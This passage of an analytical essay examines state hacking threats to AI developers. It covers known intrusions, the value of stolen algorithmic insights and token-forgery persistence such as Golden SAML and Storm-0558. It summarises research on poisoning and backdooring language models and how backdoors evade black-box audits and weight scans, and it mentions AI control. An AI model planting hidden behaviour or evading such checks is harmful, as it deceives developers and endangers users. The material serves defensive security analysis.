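On December 4, 2026, the New York Times reported that US officials suspected hackers tied to China of using AI to break into several government agencies. The affected systems included sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use, according to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). The hackers reportedly used Artex, a tool that automates attacks and lets users target many organizations in quick succession.

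Much of this is unconfirmed. The Times relied on officials, and CISA and the FBI declined to comment. The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* includes a response from the Chinese embassy in Washington, which said that China opposes hacking and accused others of using cybersecurity to smear it. Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* reports that it is unclear how extensive the breaches were, or whether they went beyond the opportunistic probing seen in earlier campaigns. Without dates of entry and discovery, the case provides no evidence of how long intruders stay.

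If the report is right, it matters mainly because tools like Artex make it cheaper to break into many companies and decide later which ones matter, which weakens Ladish's point about the expense of attacks. Artex tries large numbers of known flaws that organizations have not yet fixed, and CISA had warned that week that such tools were increasing the speed and scale of intrusions. They are less of a threat to a company that fixes known flaws promptly, and many attempts are easier to notice than one careful intruder.

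### Utilities and AI developers

The Volt Typhoon campaign is strong evidence that a state will enter networks years before it needs them and that some footholds last that long. It is weaker evidence that a state would do this to a company that isn't yet valuable. Power and water companies were already useful targets in 2023 because a war could have started at any time, whereas Larkfield's intruder would be waiting for the company to produce something worth taking.

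AI developers' networks also tend to change faster than utilities' networks. Utilities often keep control equipment for decades, so a diagram stolen in 2023 may still be accurate years later. An AI developer may move to new data centers and rewrite much of its software within two years, so an intruder would have to keep exploring and risk being caught with each new search. Leading developers also have security teams that Littleton lacked, but BRICKSTORM hit software companies too, so being a technology company is not enough protection.

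BRICKSTORM's victims were much more like AI developers, but they already had things worth stealing, such as source code and access to customers. Neither campaign is a documented case of a state entering a company that had little to steal and staying until it had more. That difference may matter less than it seems for AI developers, because an intruder who came for today's algorithmic insights could still be there more than a year later, as the BRICKSTORM group was.

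## What is publicly known about state intrusions at AI developers

Volt Typhoon's known victims ran infrastructure such as power and water, and BRICKSTORM's included law firms and software companies. Public evidence of state intrusions at AI developers is weaker. A clear case would need evidence that an intrusion occurred, that a state was responsible, and that the victim develops advanced AI. Each case in the table falls short on at least one of these.

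| Case | Did anyone get in? | Was a state responsible? | Was the victim an AI developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal forum, 2023 | Yes | OpenAI's executives did not think so | Yes |
| Phishing of OpenAI staff, 2024 | No, according to OpenAI | Suspected (China) | Yes |
| UNC6508, 2023 to 2025 | Yes | Google links the group to China | No: medical, academic and military research bodies |
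| Theft from an unnamed data center | Yes, according to unnamed sources | Not publicly stated | An unnamed leading US technology company |

### Two incidents at OpenAI

In 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their latest technology, and took details of how the company designed its AI. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its models, so apparently did not take any model weights. Executives told employees and the board about the breach in April 2023. *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* (Fox Business) reports that they did not tell law enforcement, and *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that they did not tell the public.

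Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's executives did not think the hacker had ties to a foreign government. If they were right, this was not a state intrusion. But OpenAI reached that view without involving law enforcement. The press coverage also goes back to a single New York Times article, which relied on two unnamed people, according to ThePrint's *OpenAI's internal AI details stolen in 2023 breach, NYT reports*, so the other outlets' stories are not independent accounts.

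OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) reports that a year later, in May 2024, a source the company considered credible warned it that a suspected China-based group, known as SweetSpecter, was sending phishing emails to some of its employees. The senders posed as ChatGPT users who needed help. Anyone who opened the attachment would have seen a list of error messages while malware installed itself and gave the group control of the computer.

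OpenAI said that its security systems had already blocked the emails to corporate accounts. The group had also written to employees' personal accounts, which an employer usually can't filter, though OpenAI said the attempts failed.

OpenAI itself found ChatGPT accounts that used the same infrastructure as the campaign. Their users had asked about vulnerable software and requested variations on a job recruitment message. But OpenAI relied on an outside source for both the warning and the assessment that the accounts probably belonged to SweetSpecter.

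The group had previously targeted political organizations in the Middle East, Africa and Asia, and OpenAI believed this was the first public report of it targeting an American AI company. The case supports the premise that states consider AI developers worth breaking into. It also suggests that the group was not trying very hard, since ordinary email filtering could stop the simple method it used. After a failure like this, a state might try a better method, which the public would be less likely to hear about.

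### UNC6508's two years in a research network

Google found a much longer intrusion at a medical research institution. *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor* (Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair, 2026) describes how a hacking group that Google links to China and calls UNC6508 spied on medical, academic and military research organizations in North America. The victims it describes were not AI developers, although AI was among the group's interests.

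The group usually targeted internet-facing servers running REDCap, software that medical researchers use for surveys and databases. Google could not confirm how the group broke in, but saw it looking for old, vulnerable versions that organizations had left running alongside the current one. The earliest known intrusion, at a North American medical research institution, began in September 2023.

Three months later, the group hid a custom backdoor inside REDCap's files. It recorded usernames and passwords as people signed in. Upgrading software normally removes malicious code from the old version, but this backdoor copied itself into the new version whenever an administrator upgraded REDCap. This bears on the objection that fast-growing companies replace their systems too often for footholds to last.

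More than a year after the break-in, the group used passwords stolen from REDCap to sign in to an administrator's account elsewhere in the institution. It then set up an email rule, a standard feature for enforcing company policies on messages. The rule silently forwarded a copy of any email that matched one of nearly 150 search terms, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says*. The terms covered military strategy, foreign policy, advanced technology, medical research and particular people's contact details.

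Because the rule applied to new messages, it collected information that did not exist when the group broke in. One of the search terms was chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that caused an outbreak in Guangdong, China, starting in July 2025. Whitsell and colleagues noted that this term stood out because most of the others concerned defense and technology. If the outbreak prompted it, the group was using access it gained in 2023 to answer a question that arose almost two years later. That is close to what Larkfield should fear. However, one search term is slim evidence, and the institution already had research worth stealing in 2023.

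The group was active in the institution's network until November 2025, about 26 months after it got in, but it may not have stayed hidden for all that time. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Target Medical, Military, and AI Research in North America* reports that Google had been tracking the group since early 2025, while CyberScoop's *Google exposes China espionage group that's been lurking in networks undetected* says it was discovered in late 2025. Google says only that the group went undetected for more than a year, which is at least three times Mandiant's median for espionage cases.

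Google has high confidence that a single group carried out these intrusions, because they shared infrastructure and a backdoor. The group's link to the Chinese state rests more on what the group wanted, which matches earlier Chinese espionage. The Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters, and Beijing regularly denies carrying out such hacking.

Patrick Whitsell, one of the Google researchers, told CyberScoop that the known victims "likely represent only a fraction of a larger campaign", based on the wide range of topics the group was collecting and its ability to stay hidden. Google was also still investigating several unconfirmed intrusions. His inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether any of the unidentified victims are AI developers. A group that forwards itself emails about AI has an obvious reason to try the leading AI companies. But it specialized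 in software that hospitals and universities use, which would not help it much against a company like Larkfield.

### What Google reported in September 2026

By September 2026, Google was describing UNC6508 as a group that specifically targeted proprietary AI research at the same kinds of institutions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. In June, AI had been one of many interests listed for the group. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Google also suspected the group of installing a freely downloadable AI model on cloud systems it had broken into. This would have let the hackers use the victims' computing power and keep their requests away from commercial AI companies, which might otherwise have caught them as OpenAI caught SweetSpecter's accounts.

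Google found more broadly that state spies and extortion gangs had increasingly targeted proprietary AI research and models in the second quarter of 2026. They went after AI laboratories, as well as governments, militaries and healthcare organizations that use AI. The targeted organizations were not necessarily breached, and the published summaries don't separate what state groups did to AI laboratories from what criminals did.

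The clearest thefts came from criminals. SiliconANGLE reported that one gang stole a healthcare organization's own AI model along with its drug research, then demanded money to keep them private. A state that copied the same model would not have demanded money, so the organization might never have found out.

### Claims that states are already inside

Harris and Harris of Gladstone AI still make the boldest public claim, that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. The former state hackers they interviewed know what states can do, but most outsiders can't question them or see their evidence. Gladstone also advises the US government on AI and security, which gives the brothers better access to officials than most researchers have, but also a professional interest in the problem.

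"America's Superintelligence Project", a report by Gladstone AI, gives specific evidence that the laboratories are vulnerable. Its researchers visited a data center run by a leading US technology company with former special forces personnel who specialize in cyberespionage. A former OpenAI researcher also told them about two weaknesses that could let a state steal model weights. Staff had reported one of these on the company's internal chat system, but it stayed unfixed for months, according to TIME. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that it was unclear what the claims referred to and that they appeared outdated.

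The brothers also told TIME they had heard from national security officials and data center operators that attackers stole intellectual property from a leading US technology company's AI data center. In a separate case, attackers targeted a component whose failure would have shut down a similar data center for months.

The theft may well have happened, since officials and operators are the people most likely to know. But TIME's account doesn't name the company, the attacker or the date, or specify whether the stolen property included model weights. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether it was state espionage or how long the attackers had been in the network. The story had also passed through at least two sets of people before it reached readers.

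Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organization, told TIME that criminal gangs are publicly known to have hacked into the intellectual property of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, and that China's intelligence services are far more capable than those gangs. This is a good reason to think that China could get into an AI developer's network. It is weaker evidence that China has done so, because that also depends on how much China wants to and what else its hackers are doing.

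The word "every" makes the Gladstone claim much harder to support. If there are five leading laboratories and each independently has an 80 percent chance of having a Chinese intruder, the chance that all five have one is about 33 percent. For a 90 percent chance that all five do, each would need a chance of about 98 percent. A 30 percent chance at each laboratory would make it 83 percent likely that at least one has an intruder.

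The laboratories' chances of being compromised are probably not independent. The laboratories share cloud companies, software and a small pool of staff, so one compromised supplier could expose several of them. Compared with the simple calculation, this makes it more plausible that every laboratory has been compromised and less certain that at least one has.

"Penetrated" is also a loose term. It could describe a hidden foothold in a company's sign-in system or an employee who passes gossip to a foreign government. Only some kinds of access would help an intruder copy a model trained years later.

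### Google's report of no direct attacks

The best contrary evidence comes from Google. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reported no direct attacks on frontier models, the most advanced AI models, by the state hacking groups it tracked during 2025. Google is well placed to notice such attacks because it develops frontier models itself and its investigators work inside many other companies' networks. If state groups had often attacked models using familiar methods, Google would probably have seen some of the attacks.

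However, an early foothold would not count as an attack on a model. Larkfield's intruder spent two years in the office network and never touched the servers that held the model, so an investigator could truthfully have reported no attacks on Larkfield's models during that time.

The finding also covers only groups that Google already tracked. UNC6508 broke into the medical research institution in 2023, but Google did not start tracking the group until 2025, so a Google report at the end of 2024 would have missed the intrusion.

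States might have less need to break in, according to Google's researchers, because anyone with ordinary access to an AI service can send it large numbers of questions and train another model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Google described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, apparently aimed at copying its Gemini model's reasoning ability. It attributed the attempts it saw to private companies and researchers around the world.

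Distillation can partly substitute for theft, because it can reproduce some of a model's abilities without an intruder whom the developer could find and remove. But it doesn't yield the weights, and it works only on models that the developer lets outsiders use. A state that wanted a dangerous model before its release, or one the developer had decided not to release, would still have to get inside the developer's network.

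### How much silence and rumor are worth

How much a developer should be reassured by hearing of no state intrusions at other developers depends on how often such intrusions become public. Someone has to find the intruder, and then the victim or the government has to talk about it. A company may stay quiet for fear of losing customers, and investigators may want to keep watching the hackers, as federal officials did at Littleton. In OpenAI's case, about 15 months passed between the staff meeting and the newspaper report.

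Suppose Larkfield's head of security thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a state has a foothold in the company's network. She assumes that investigators find half of such footholds within two years and that one in five of those becomes public, so any given foothold has a 10 percent chance of becoming public. If two years pass without a public report about Larkfield, her estimate should fall only to about 47 percent. If 60 percent of footholds became public, her estimate would fall to about 29 percent.

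The weight of a rumor also depends on how likely it would be to circulate if it were false. Security specialists may say that a company "must be" compromised because they know its defenses are weak, without knowing of an intruder. Suppose that such a rumor about Larkfield would circulate 90 percent of the time if a state had a foothold there, and 60 percent of the time if not. Hearing it should raise her estimate from 50 percent to 60 percent. If the rumor and the two years of silence don't affect each other, together they leave her estimate at about 57 percent.

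These inputs are invented, and anyone who knows of a specific intrusion would be right to ignore them. For everyone else, a search of Larkfield's network by good investigators would be more informative than another rumor or another year without reports of an intrusion, though finding nothing wouldn't prove that the network has no intruders.

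## What an intruder gains before valuable weights exist

When an intruder entered Larkfield's network, the company's only model was not worth the risk of a large transfer. But within a few months, the intruder could have collected passwords, learned who ran which systems, read source code and plans for the next cluster, and copied research. Later security improvements, such as changing the stolen passwords, would make some of this useless, but Larkfield can't take back a training method that a foreign intelligence service has already read.

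The table ranks the gains from easiest to hardest for Larkfield to cancel. The range for algorithmic insights comes from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. The other lifetimes are rough judgments based on how often companies replace each thing.

| What the intruder gains | How long it stays useful | What later hardening does |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords and sign-in tokens | Hours to about a year | Cancels them, if the intruder can't steal the new ones |
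| Signing keys | Often several years | Cancels them, if Larkfield replaces every key the intruder could have copied |
| Maps of systems and who administers them | One or two years | Makes most of the map wrong |
| A position in the build system | Until someone removes it | Ends it, but doesn't repair software already built |
| Source code that reveals weaknesses | Until Larkfield fixes the flaws or drops the code | Cancels only the flaws that Larkfield finds |
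| Designs and supplier lists for the next cluster | As long as the cluster runs | Little, unless Larkfield changes the design or the suppliers |
| Knowledge of staff | Up to a whole career | Makes recruiting them harder |
| Changes to training data or code | The life of the model, and possibly of its successors | Nothing, unless Larkfield finds the changes or starts again from clean data |
| Algorithmic insights | Weeks to years | Nothing |

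### Passwords, maps and code

Some passwords survive a company-wide reset because they belong to programs rather than people. Engineers sometimes leave them in code by mistake. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an earlier RAND figure that 5.5 of every 1,000 changes uploaded to GitHub, a popular site for storing code, contain an unprotected password or key. If Larkfield's engineers made 100,000 changes a year and the same rate applied, about 550 would contain one. An intruder who can read the code can use each password or key until someone notices and cancels it.

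A signing key lets its holder vouch for a user or a piece of software. An intruder copies the key and leaves the original in place. Larkfield also relies on some keys that belong to outsiders, such as the authorities that certify websites, and can't replace those itself.

A map of the network goes out of date when Larkfield moves to a new data center. A list of its administrators stays useful longer, because the people who run the old systems will probably help build the new ones. An intruder in the build system, which turns engineers' code into finished software, can change the software after the engineers have reviewed it. Removing the intruder stops further changes, but Larkfield would also have to rebuild everything the system had produced while the intruder had access.

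Stolen source code can become more useful with time. The intruder can search it for flaws on its own computers, where Larkfield can't see, and search it again whenever better tools appear. An opinion piece, The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, warns that stolen AI models could help Chinese hackers find zero-days, and a state could use the same models to search stolen code. Zero-days in common software sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. Flaws in Larkfield's private software may stay usable for longer than those, because the outside researchers who might report them never see the code.

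### Plans for the next cluster, and the people who will run it

Developers plan large clusters years before they use them. A state that steals Larkfield's supplier list learns which companies to break into while the order is still open and the equipment is easiest to tamper with. For the highest level of protection, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose using separate suppliers for separate projects, so that one compromised supplier doesn't expose every project. That is hard with AI chips, because few companies make them.

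Anyone can read the draft SL5 standard, so the general design of a strong enclave is largely public. An intruder at Larkfield would learn the details that the standard leaves open, such as which supplier can connect remotely to repair the cooling system.

The experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues were most worried about human intelligence, meaning attempts to recruit, pressure or deceive people. An intruder who reads email and chat can learn who is in debt, who feels passed over for promotion, who has family in the intruder's country, and who knows the most. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner guessed that only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know the key details of any one breakthrough. He saw this as good news because a laboratory could vet and monitor so few people, but an intruder could also identify them from internal messages.

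Stricter vetting in Larkfield's third year might catch an employee whom the service had recruited the year before, but it would do nothing about employees who had already left. Former employees take what they know to their next job and may not realize that some of it is secret.

### Why algorithmic insights are hard to lock up

Most staff can use a model without holding a copy of its weights, but researchers can't improve a training method without knowing what it is. Locking up one copy of the method also doesn't protect the copies in documents and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to steal insights, including six that RAND's earlier study of weights didn't list. The six include drawing secrets out of staff in friendly conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

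In one fictional example, a researcher asks a colleague on another team how a training recipe depends on the data. If the company has no internal barriers, the colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and the researcher downloads it to her laptop. Anyone who controls one of their accounts then has a method worth hundreds of millions of dollars in saved computing. With modest restrictions, the researcher gets only a summary. Under the strictest restrictions, the two teams work in separate buildings, and she doesn't know who has the recipe.

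Even if Larkfield adopted the strictest rules in its third year, they would protect only what the intruder had not already read. The rules could also have gaps. Some developers give AI coding assistants access to all their code, and an assistant may then show an employee code from files the employee has no permission to open. An intruder using that employee's account would see it too.

Aschenbrenner thought laboratories could nevertheless keep such secrets. He pointed to trading firms that keep their advantage even though their staff could give it away in an hour's conversation.

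### What stolen insights could be worth

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that better algorithms halve computing needs about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. It draws on more than 200 test results on two standard collections of text, from 2012 to 2023. At the eight-month rate, the same computing goes about 2.8 times as far each year (2^(12/8)).

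Suppose Larkfield's methods are two years ahead of a rival's and it spends $100 million on computing for a training run. If the computing needed for a given result halves every eight months, the rival would need eight times as much (2^(24/8)) to match the result, at a cost of $800 million. The cost would be about $330 million with a halving time of 14 months and $2.8 billion with one of 5 months. By stealing the methods, the rival would save everything above $100 million, and it would save again on its next model.

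The saving shrinks quickly if the rival is close behind. A six-month lead is worth a factor of only about 1.7. An insight also loses its value when the rival discovers it independently or something better replaces it.

*Situational Awareness* puts the value much higher, as equivalent to 10 to 100 times as much computing. Aschenbrenner assumed that algorithms improve about threefold a year, close to the measured rate, and that American laboratories would be years ahead if they kept their secrets. At that rate, a factor of 10 takes about two years and a factor of 100 about four. The lead looked shorter in 2025, when The Cipher Brief cited estimates that Chinese AI was 7 to 10 months behind. If the whole gap were due to algorithms, it would be worth about 1.8 to 2.4 times as much computing. Aschenbrenner could reply that the gap was small because the secrets were already leaking.

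This high value is part of why he wanted the strongest protection for algorithmic secrets years earlier than for weights. If he was right, a developer's network can hold very valuable secrets long before it holds a dangerous model, and a state can justify breaking in without counting on the developer's future success.

Even a modest lead could be worth stealing, because the measured rate covers only a model's main training and leaves out cheaper techniques that developers apply afterward, such as training on people's ratings of the model's answers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a state that stole that technique before its publication could have improved every language model it trained from then on.

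Progress also comes unevenly, which the yearly average doesn't show. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which most current language models use. Most of the rest came from a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text used to train it. Researchers published both advances, so anyone could use them. Leading laboratories now publish much less, and the next advance of that size might stay inside one company. An intruder can't predict when it will come, so there is good reason to keep a foothold instead of copying everything once and leaving.

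The same study found much smaller gains with small amounts of computing power. Stolen methods are therefore worth most to a state that can afford large training runs, and may be worth little to anyone else.

### Tampering with a model before it exists

An intruder who can change files as well as read them can alter what goes into a future model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which gives it hidden behavior that serves the attacker. A subverted coding model might write slightly insecure software for government users and good software for everyone else. Larkfield's intruder could tamper with the training data in the second year, lose every foothold, and still get the model it wanted in the third without ever entering the enclave.

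An attacker can try to plant hidden behavior in a model from outside the developer's network, because developers train their models on text from the public web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 malicious documents were enough to do this in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights). The number needed stayed about the same even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

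In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether later training removes such behavior. They built AI agents from scratch, made 0.1 percent of the initial training text malicious, and used only clean data after that. When prompts contained a trigger, the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on about 93 percent of them, and the smallest did so on 13 percent. Without the trigger, the agents almost never ran the command, and they scored about as well on tests of ability as agents trained without malicious data. These agents were much smaller than leading models, and a different kind of trigger worked on only about 10 percent of prompts. Still, the results suggest that a developer can't rely on clean data late in training to remove what an attacker planted early.

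A foothold makes tampering more reliable. Outsiders can't tell whether their documents will get past the developer's filters, whereas an intruder can study the filters or replace them with worse ones. An intruder can also reach the mostly private data that developers use to refine a model after its main training. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check this data less carefully than text from the web. They also warn that a compromised model could pass its hidden loyalties on to its successors if the developer trains them on text the model generated.

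Training software and tests are possible targets too. Banerjee and Aarne find it quite plausible that attackers would plant bugs to slow down a rival's AI development, especially in an arms race. Tampering with tests could be worse for a developer like Larkfield, which plans to strengthen its security once its models become dangerous. If an intruder altered a test so that it missed dangerous abilities, Larkfield would delay those measures.

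It is unclear how likely a state is to do any of this. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers but think sabotage is unlikely while AI is not yet central to weapons. Unlike quiet theft, tampering could also produce a strange result in training that starts an investigation.

### How a developer could find tampering

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers store data so that nobody can alter it unnoticed, and compare a file's cryptographic fingerprint with one recorded earlier. But a matching fingerprint shows only that the file hasn't changed since the developer recorded the first one, so a file the intruder had altered before then would pass. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest feeding known malicious samples to the filters from time to time, which could reveal that someone had replaced a filter.

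Screening training data is difficult at the scale of a leading model. Banerjee and Aarne consider a model trained on 100 trillion tokens and a filter that catches 99.9 percent of malicious text. For 250 documents to get through, an attacker must plant about 250,000, still only 0.0003 percent of the training data. Their calculation assumes 250 documents would be enough for a model hundreds of times larger than any in the experiments.

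Screening works better on smaller data sets. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage extreme harmful acts in favor of a particular politician, but only in narrow circumstances. Monitoring the training data identified malicious examples even when they made up about 3 percent of it, though false alarms increased as the share fell. Banerjee and Aarne describe a subtler attack that got past an AI screener even when the researchers had told the screener exactly how the attack worked.

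Testing the finished models was much less effective. Lamerton and Roger tried several ways of questioning them, but auditors who didn't know which politician to look for could hardly tell them from normal models. Knowing the politician helped, but detection remained low. If Larkfield suspected a particular state, it would have a better idea of what to ask about, but these results suggest it would probably still miss the problem.

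Looking inside the model is more promising, though so far only in small experiments. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, from the weights alone, without running the models. An attacker who knew the method defeated it in all 16 attempts, and at least one of the techniques didn't weaken the backdoor. Traces of the trigger remained in some of those weights, so a better scan might still find them. The two models tested were small, and the backdoors were added by fine-tuning finished models, not by malicious data in the main training.

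An intruder who is still present when the weights exist could also change them directly. Banerjee and Aarne expect crude changes to stand out because the model's performance would suddenly drop. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, made a much subtler change, planting a hidden response in a small model, Phi-2, by altering about 0.0002 percent of its weights. On eight ordinary prompts, the model's first choice for the next token never changed. A fingerprint comparison would reveal even this change if Larkfield had a trustworthy record of the original weights.

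Since none of these checks can prove that a model is clean, Banerjee and Aarne also recommend AI control: monitoring a model and limiting what it can do on the assumption that someone may have tampered with it. That would reduce the harm from changes Larkfield missed. But the precautions take time and money, and Larkfield may be tempted to relax them for a model it trained in a secure new enclave, even if the data came from the old network.

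## Keeping access through sign-in systems: forged tokens and rogue applications

The key that signs the identity provider's tokens would do more to keep Larkfield's intruder inside than anything else it could copy in its first months. Whoever holds that key can sign in as any employee from anywhere, so the intruder would still have access even if Larkfield wiped every laptop it owns. An intruder can get a similar result by taking over the programs that staff connect to their work accounts. Neither method needs malware on Larkfield's machines, so a search for malware won't detect either one.

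### How a service recognizes an employee

With single sign-on, a Larkfield researcher who opens the code repository goes through four steps, most of them too quick to notice.

1. The repository finds that she hasn't signed in and sends her browser to the identity provider.
2. The identity provider checks her password and a second factor, such as a code on her phone.
3. It creates a token containing her name, her permissions and an expiry time, and signs it with a private key that only it should hold.
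4. Her browser passes the token to the repository, which checks the signature and lets her in.

The repository doesn't check the researcher's password or phone. It checks the token's signature, which proves only that whoever made the token had the private key. An intruder with a copy of the key can make a token and go straight to the fourth step. Resetting the researcher's password doesn't stop this, because it affects only the second step, which the intruder skips.

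### Golden SAML

Reiner (2017) first described this attack in *Golden SAML*, written for the security company CyberArk. SAML is a common standard for sign-in tokens. A forger can choose the user, the permissions and the expiry time, and some services will even admit a user who doesn't exist. Reiner also pointed out that the signing key did not renew automatically, so a stolen copy could work for a long time. Amazon's cloud service rejected tokens more than five minutes old, but someone with the key can make a new one.

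Reiner did not consider this a software flaw, because an intruder must already control the account that runs the sign-in server to take the key. The technique is no use for breaking in, but it suits an intruder who already has access and wants to be able to return. Reiner expected a careful forger to be extremely difficult to detect.

Tampered SolarWinds software gave a Russian group access to servers on victims' own networks, but the email the group wanted was in Microsoft's cloud. According to SANS, a security training organization, the group reached the email by forging sign-in tokens with private keys stolen from victims' sign-in servers.

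Moving the identity provider to the cloud does not necessarily remove the problem. Semperis (2024), which sells protection for identity systems, announced a variant called Silver SAML, in which the forged tokens appear to come from Microsoft's cloud identity provider and open other companies' services, such as Salesforce. In July 2026, Mathew (2026) of Mandiant still ranked the original technique among the most effective ways to forge a sign-in to Microsoft-based systems. During an authorized test attack on a client, Mandiant found that mismatched settings can leave the live key exposed on the server when staff replace signing keys by hand. A company that follows the standard advice may therefore still be vulnerable.

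### Storm-0558 and the key from 2016

The fullest public account of a stolen signing key is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board brought together US officials and private experts to study major hacking incidents. In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which the board linked to the Chinese government, read email at 22 organizations and in more than 500 personal accounts. Its targets included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

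The group forged its tokens with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. But it replaced consumer keys by hand, and after a large cloud outage linked to that process, it stopped replacing them. It had no alert to warn staff that a key was too old. A separate flaw in how its email service checked tokens let the group use this consumer key to get into government and company mailboxes.

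The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the intrusion on June 15, 2023, because the department paid for a premium service that logged each time a program read a mailbox. Its staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi," that flagged programs behaving differently from usual. The rule had raised false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but the staff investigated anyway. Few of the other victims, if any, had bought these logs.

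Microsoft first assumed, wrongly, that the group had stolen passwords or taken over devices, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices. The devices didn't help because the group had never needed them. Eight days after the State Department's warning, Microsoft invalidated the key, and Storm-0558 almost immediately began phishing for access to the same mailboxes. The group also kept trying to use the invalidated key. Nobody else had any reason to sign tokens with it, so each attempt helped Microsoft trace what the group had done.

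Microsoft could not establish how the group had obtained the key. It drew up 46 hypotheses, including that the group had used a quantum computer to break its encryption. In September 2023, it said that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when a program fails. It soon realized that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but it did not correct this until March 2024. It also could not rule out that the group had taken other keys.

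Storm-0558 may have obtained the signing key it used to forge tokens in an earlier intrusion. Microsoft told the Cyber Safety Review Board that the group was in Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021 and obtained sensitive information about the company's sign-in systems. The group got in through an engineer from Affirmed Networks, a company Microsoft had bought in 2020. Microsoft believes the group compromised the engineer's device before the purchase. After the purchase, Microsoft issued the credentials that let the device connect to its network.

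If the group took the key during that intrusion, it had the key for 21 to 25 months before the first known use, about as long as Larkfield's intruder waited. But Microsoft has no direct evidence connecting the two intrusions, and it did not keep the logs that could have shown whether they were connected. The route through Affirmed Networks is better supported. It is a real example of a company bringing a foothold into its own, better-defended network, as the argument about early footholds requires.

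### Applications with standing access

OAuth is a standard that lets a program use an account without learning its password. For example, when an employee wants an AI assistant to read her calendar, she approves a list of permissions, and the calendar service gives the assistant a token. The assistant can then read her calendar at any hour until the permission expires or someone revokes it. Administrators can also give an application permissions of its own, such as reading every mailbox in the company. Such an application never has to provide a second factor, because no person is signing in.

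The SolarWinds group, which Microsoft now calls Midnight Blizzard, used such applications against Microsoft, which detected the breach on January 12, 2024 (Microsoft, 2024). The group first tried common passwords on a small number of accounts. To avoid attention, it made few attempts and spread them across many home internet connections. This got it into an old test account that had no second factor.

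From there, it found an old test application that still had extensive rights in Microsoft's corporate systems. It created more applications and a new user account to approve them, then used the old application to give the new ones access to mailboxes. SpecterOps' *Microsoft Breach* (2024), a reconstruction by outside security researchers, suggests that the old application was essential. A user can't approve more rights than they already have, so an ordinary new account could not have opened executives' mailboxes by itself.

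The group read the email of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal staff, according to Valence's *The Latest Microsoft Midnight Blizzard Breach is a Wakeup Call* (2024). Microsoft later disclosed that the group had also reached source code and internal systems. Microsoft warned that an intruder with a rogue application can keep its access even after losing the account it first broke into. It also said its current rules would require a second factor if the same team set up the test environment today. Those rules had not protected the existing environment, which should worry any developer that plans to tighten its rules later.

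Starting in mid-2025, criminals posing as IT support called employees at many companies and talked them into granting access to an application disguised as one of Salesforce's own tools, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Maps Three Salesforce Attack Paths* (2026). Many companies keep their customer records in Salesforce. Google was among the victims, though the callers got mostly public business contacts before Google cut them off.

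### Tokens stolen from a tool's maker

An intruder can also steal tokens from the company that makes the tool, without going through the employee. Drift, an AI chat product sold by Salesloft, connects to its customers' Salesforce accounts. Between August 8 and 18, 2025, a group that Google calls UNC6395 used stolen Drift tokens to export data from many of these accounts. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, concluded that the group mainly wanted credentials, because it searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys. Google first thought that only Salesforce connections were affected, but two days after publishing its findings, it told Drift customers to treat every token connected to the product as stolen.

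The theft potentially exposed more than 700 organizations, including the security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks. Salesloft traced it to an intruder who had been in its GitHub account as early as March, according to The Hacker News. That was about five months before the first known use of the tokens.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on August 20. But according to a security executive cited in IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?* (2026), the group had apparently copied other secrets from the customers' data, which would work until each customer replaced them. In January 2026, the food-delivery company Grubhub confirmed a breach in which the attackers reportedly used data from the Drift thefts.

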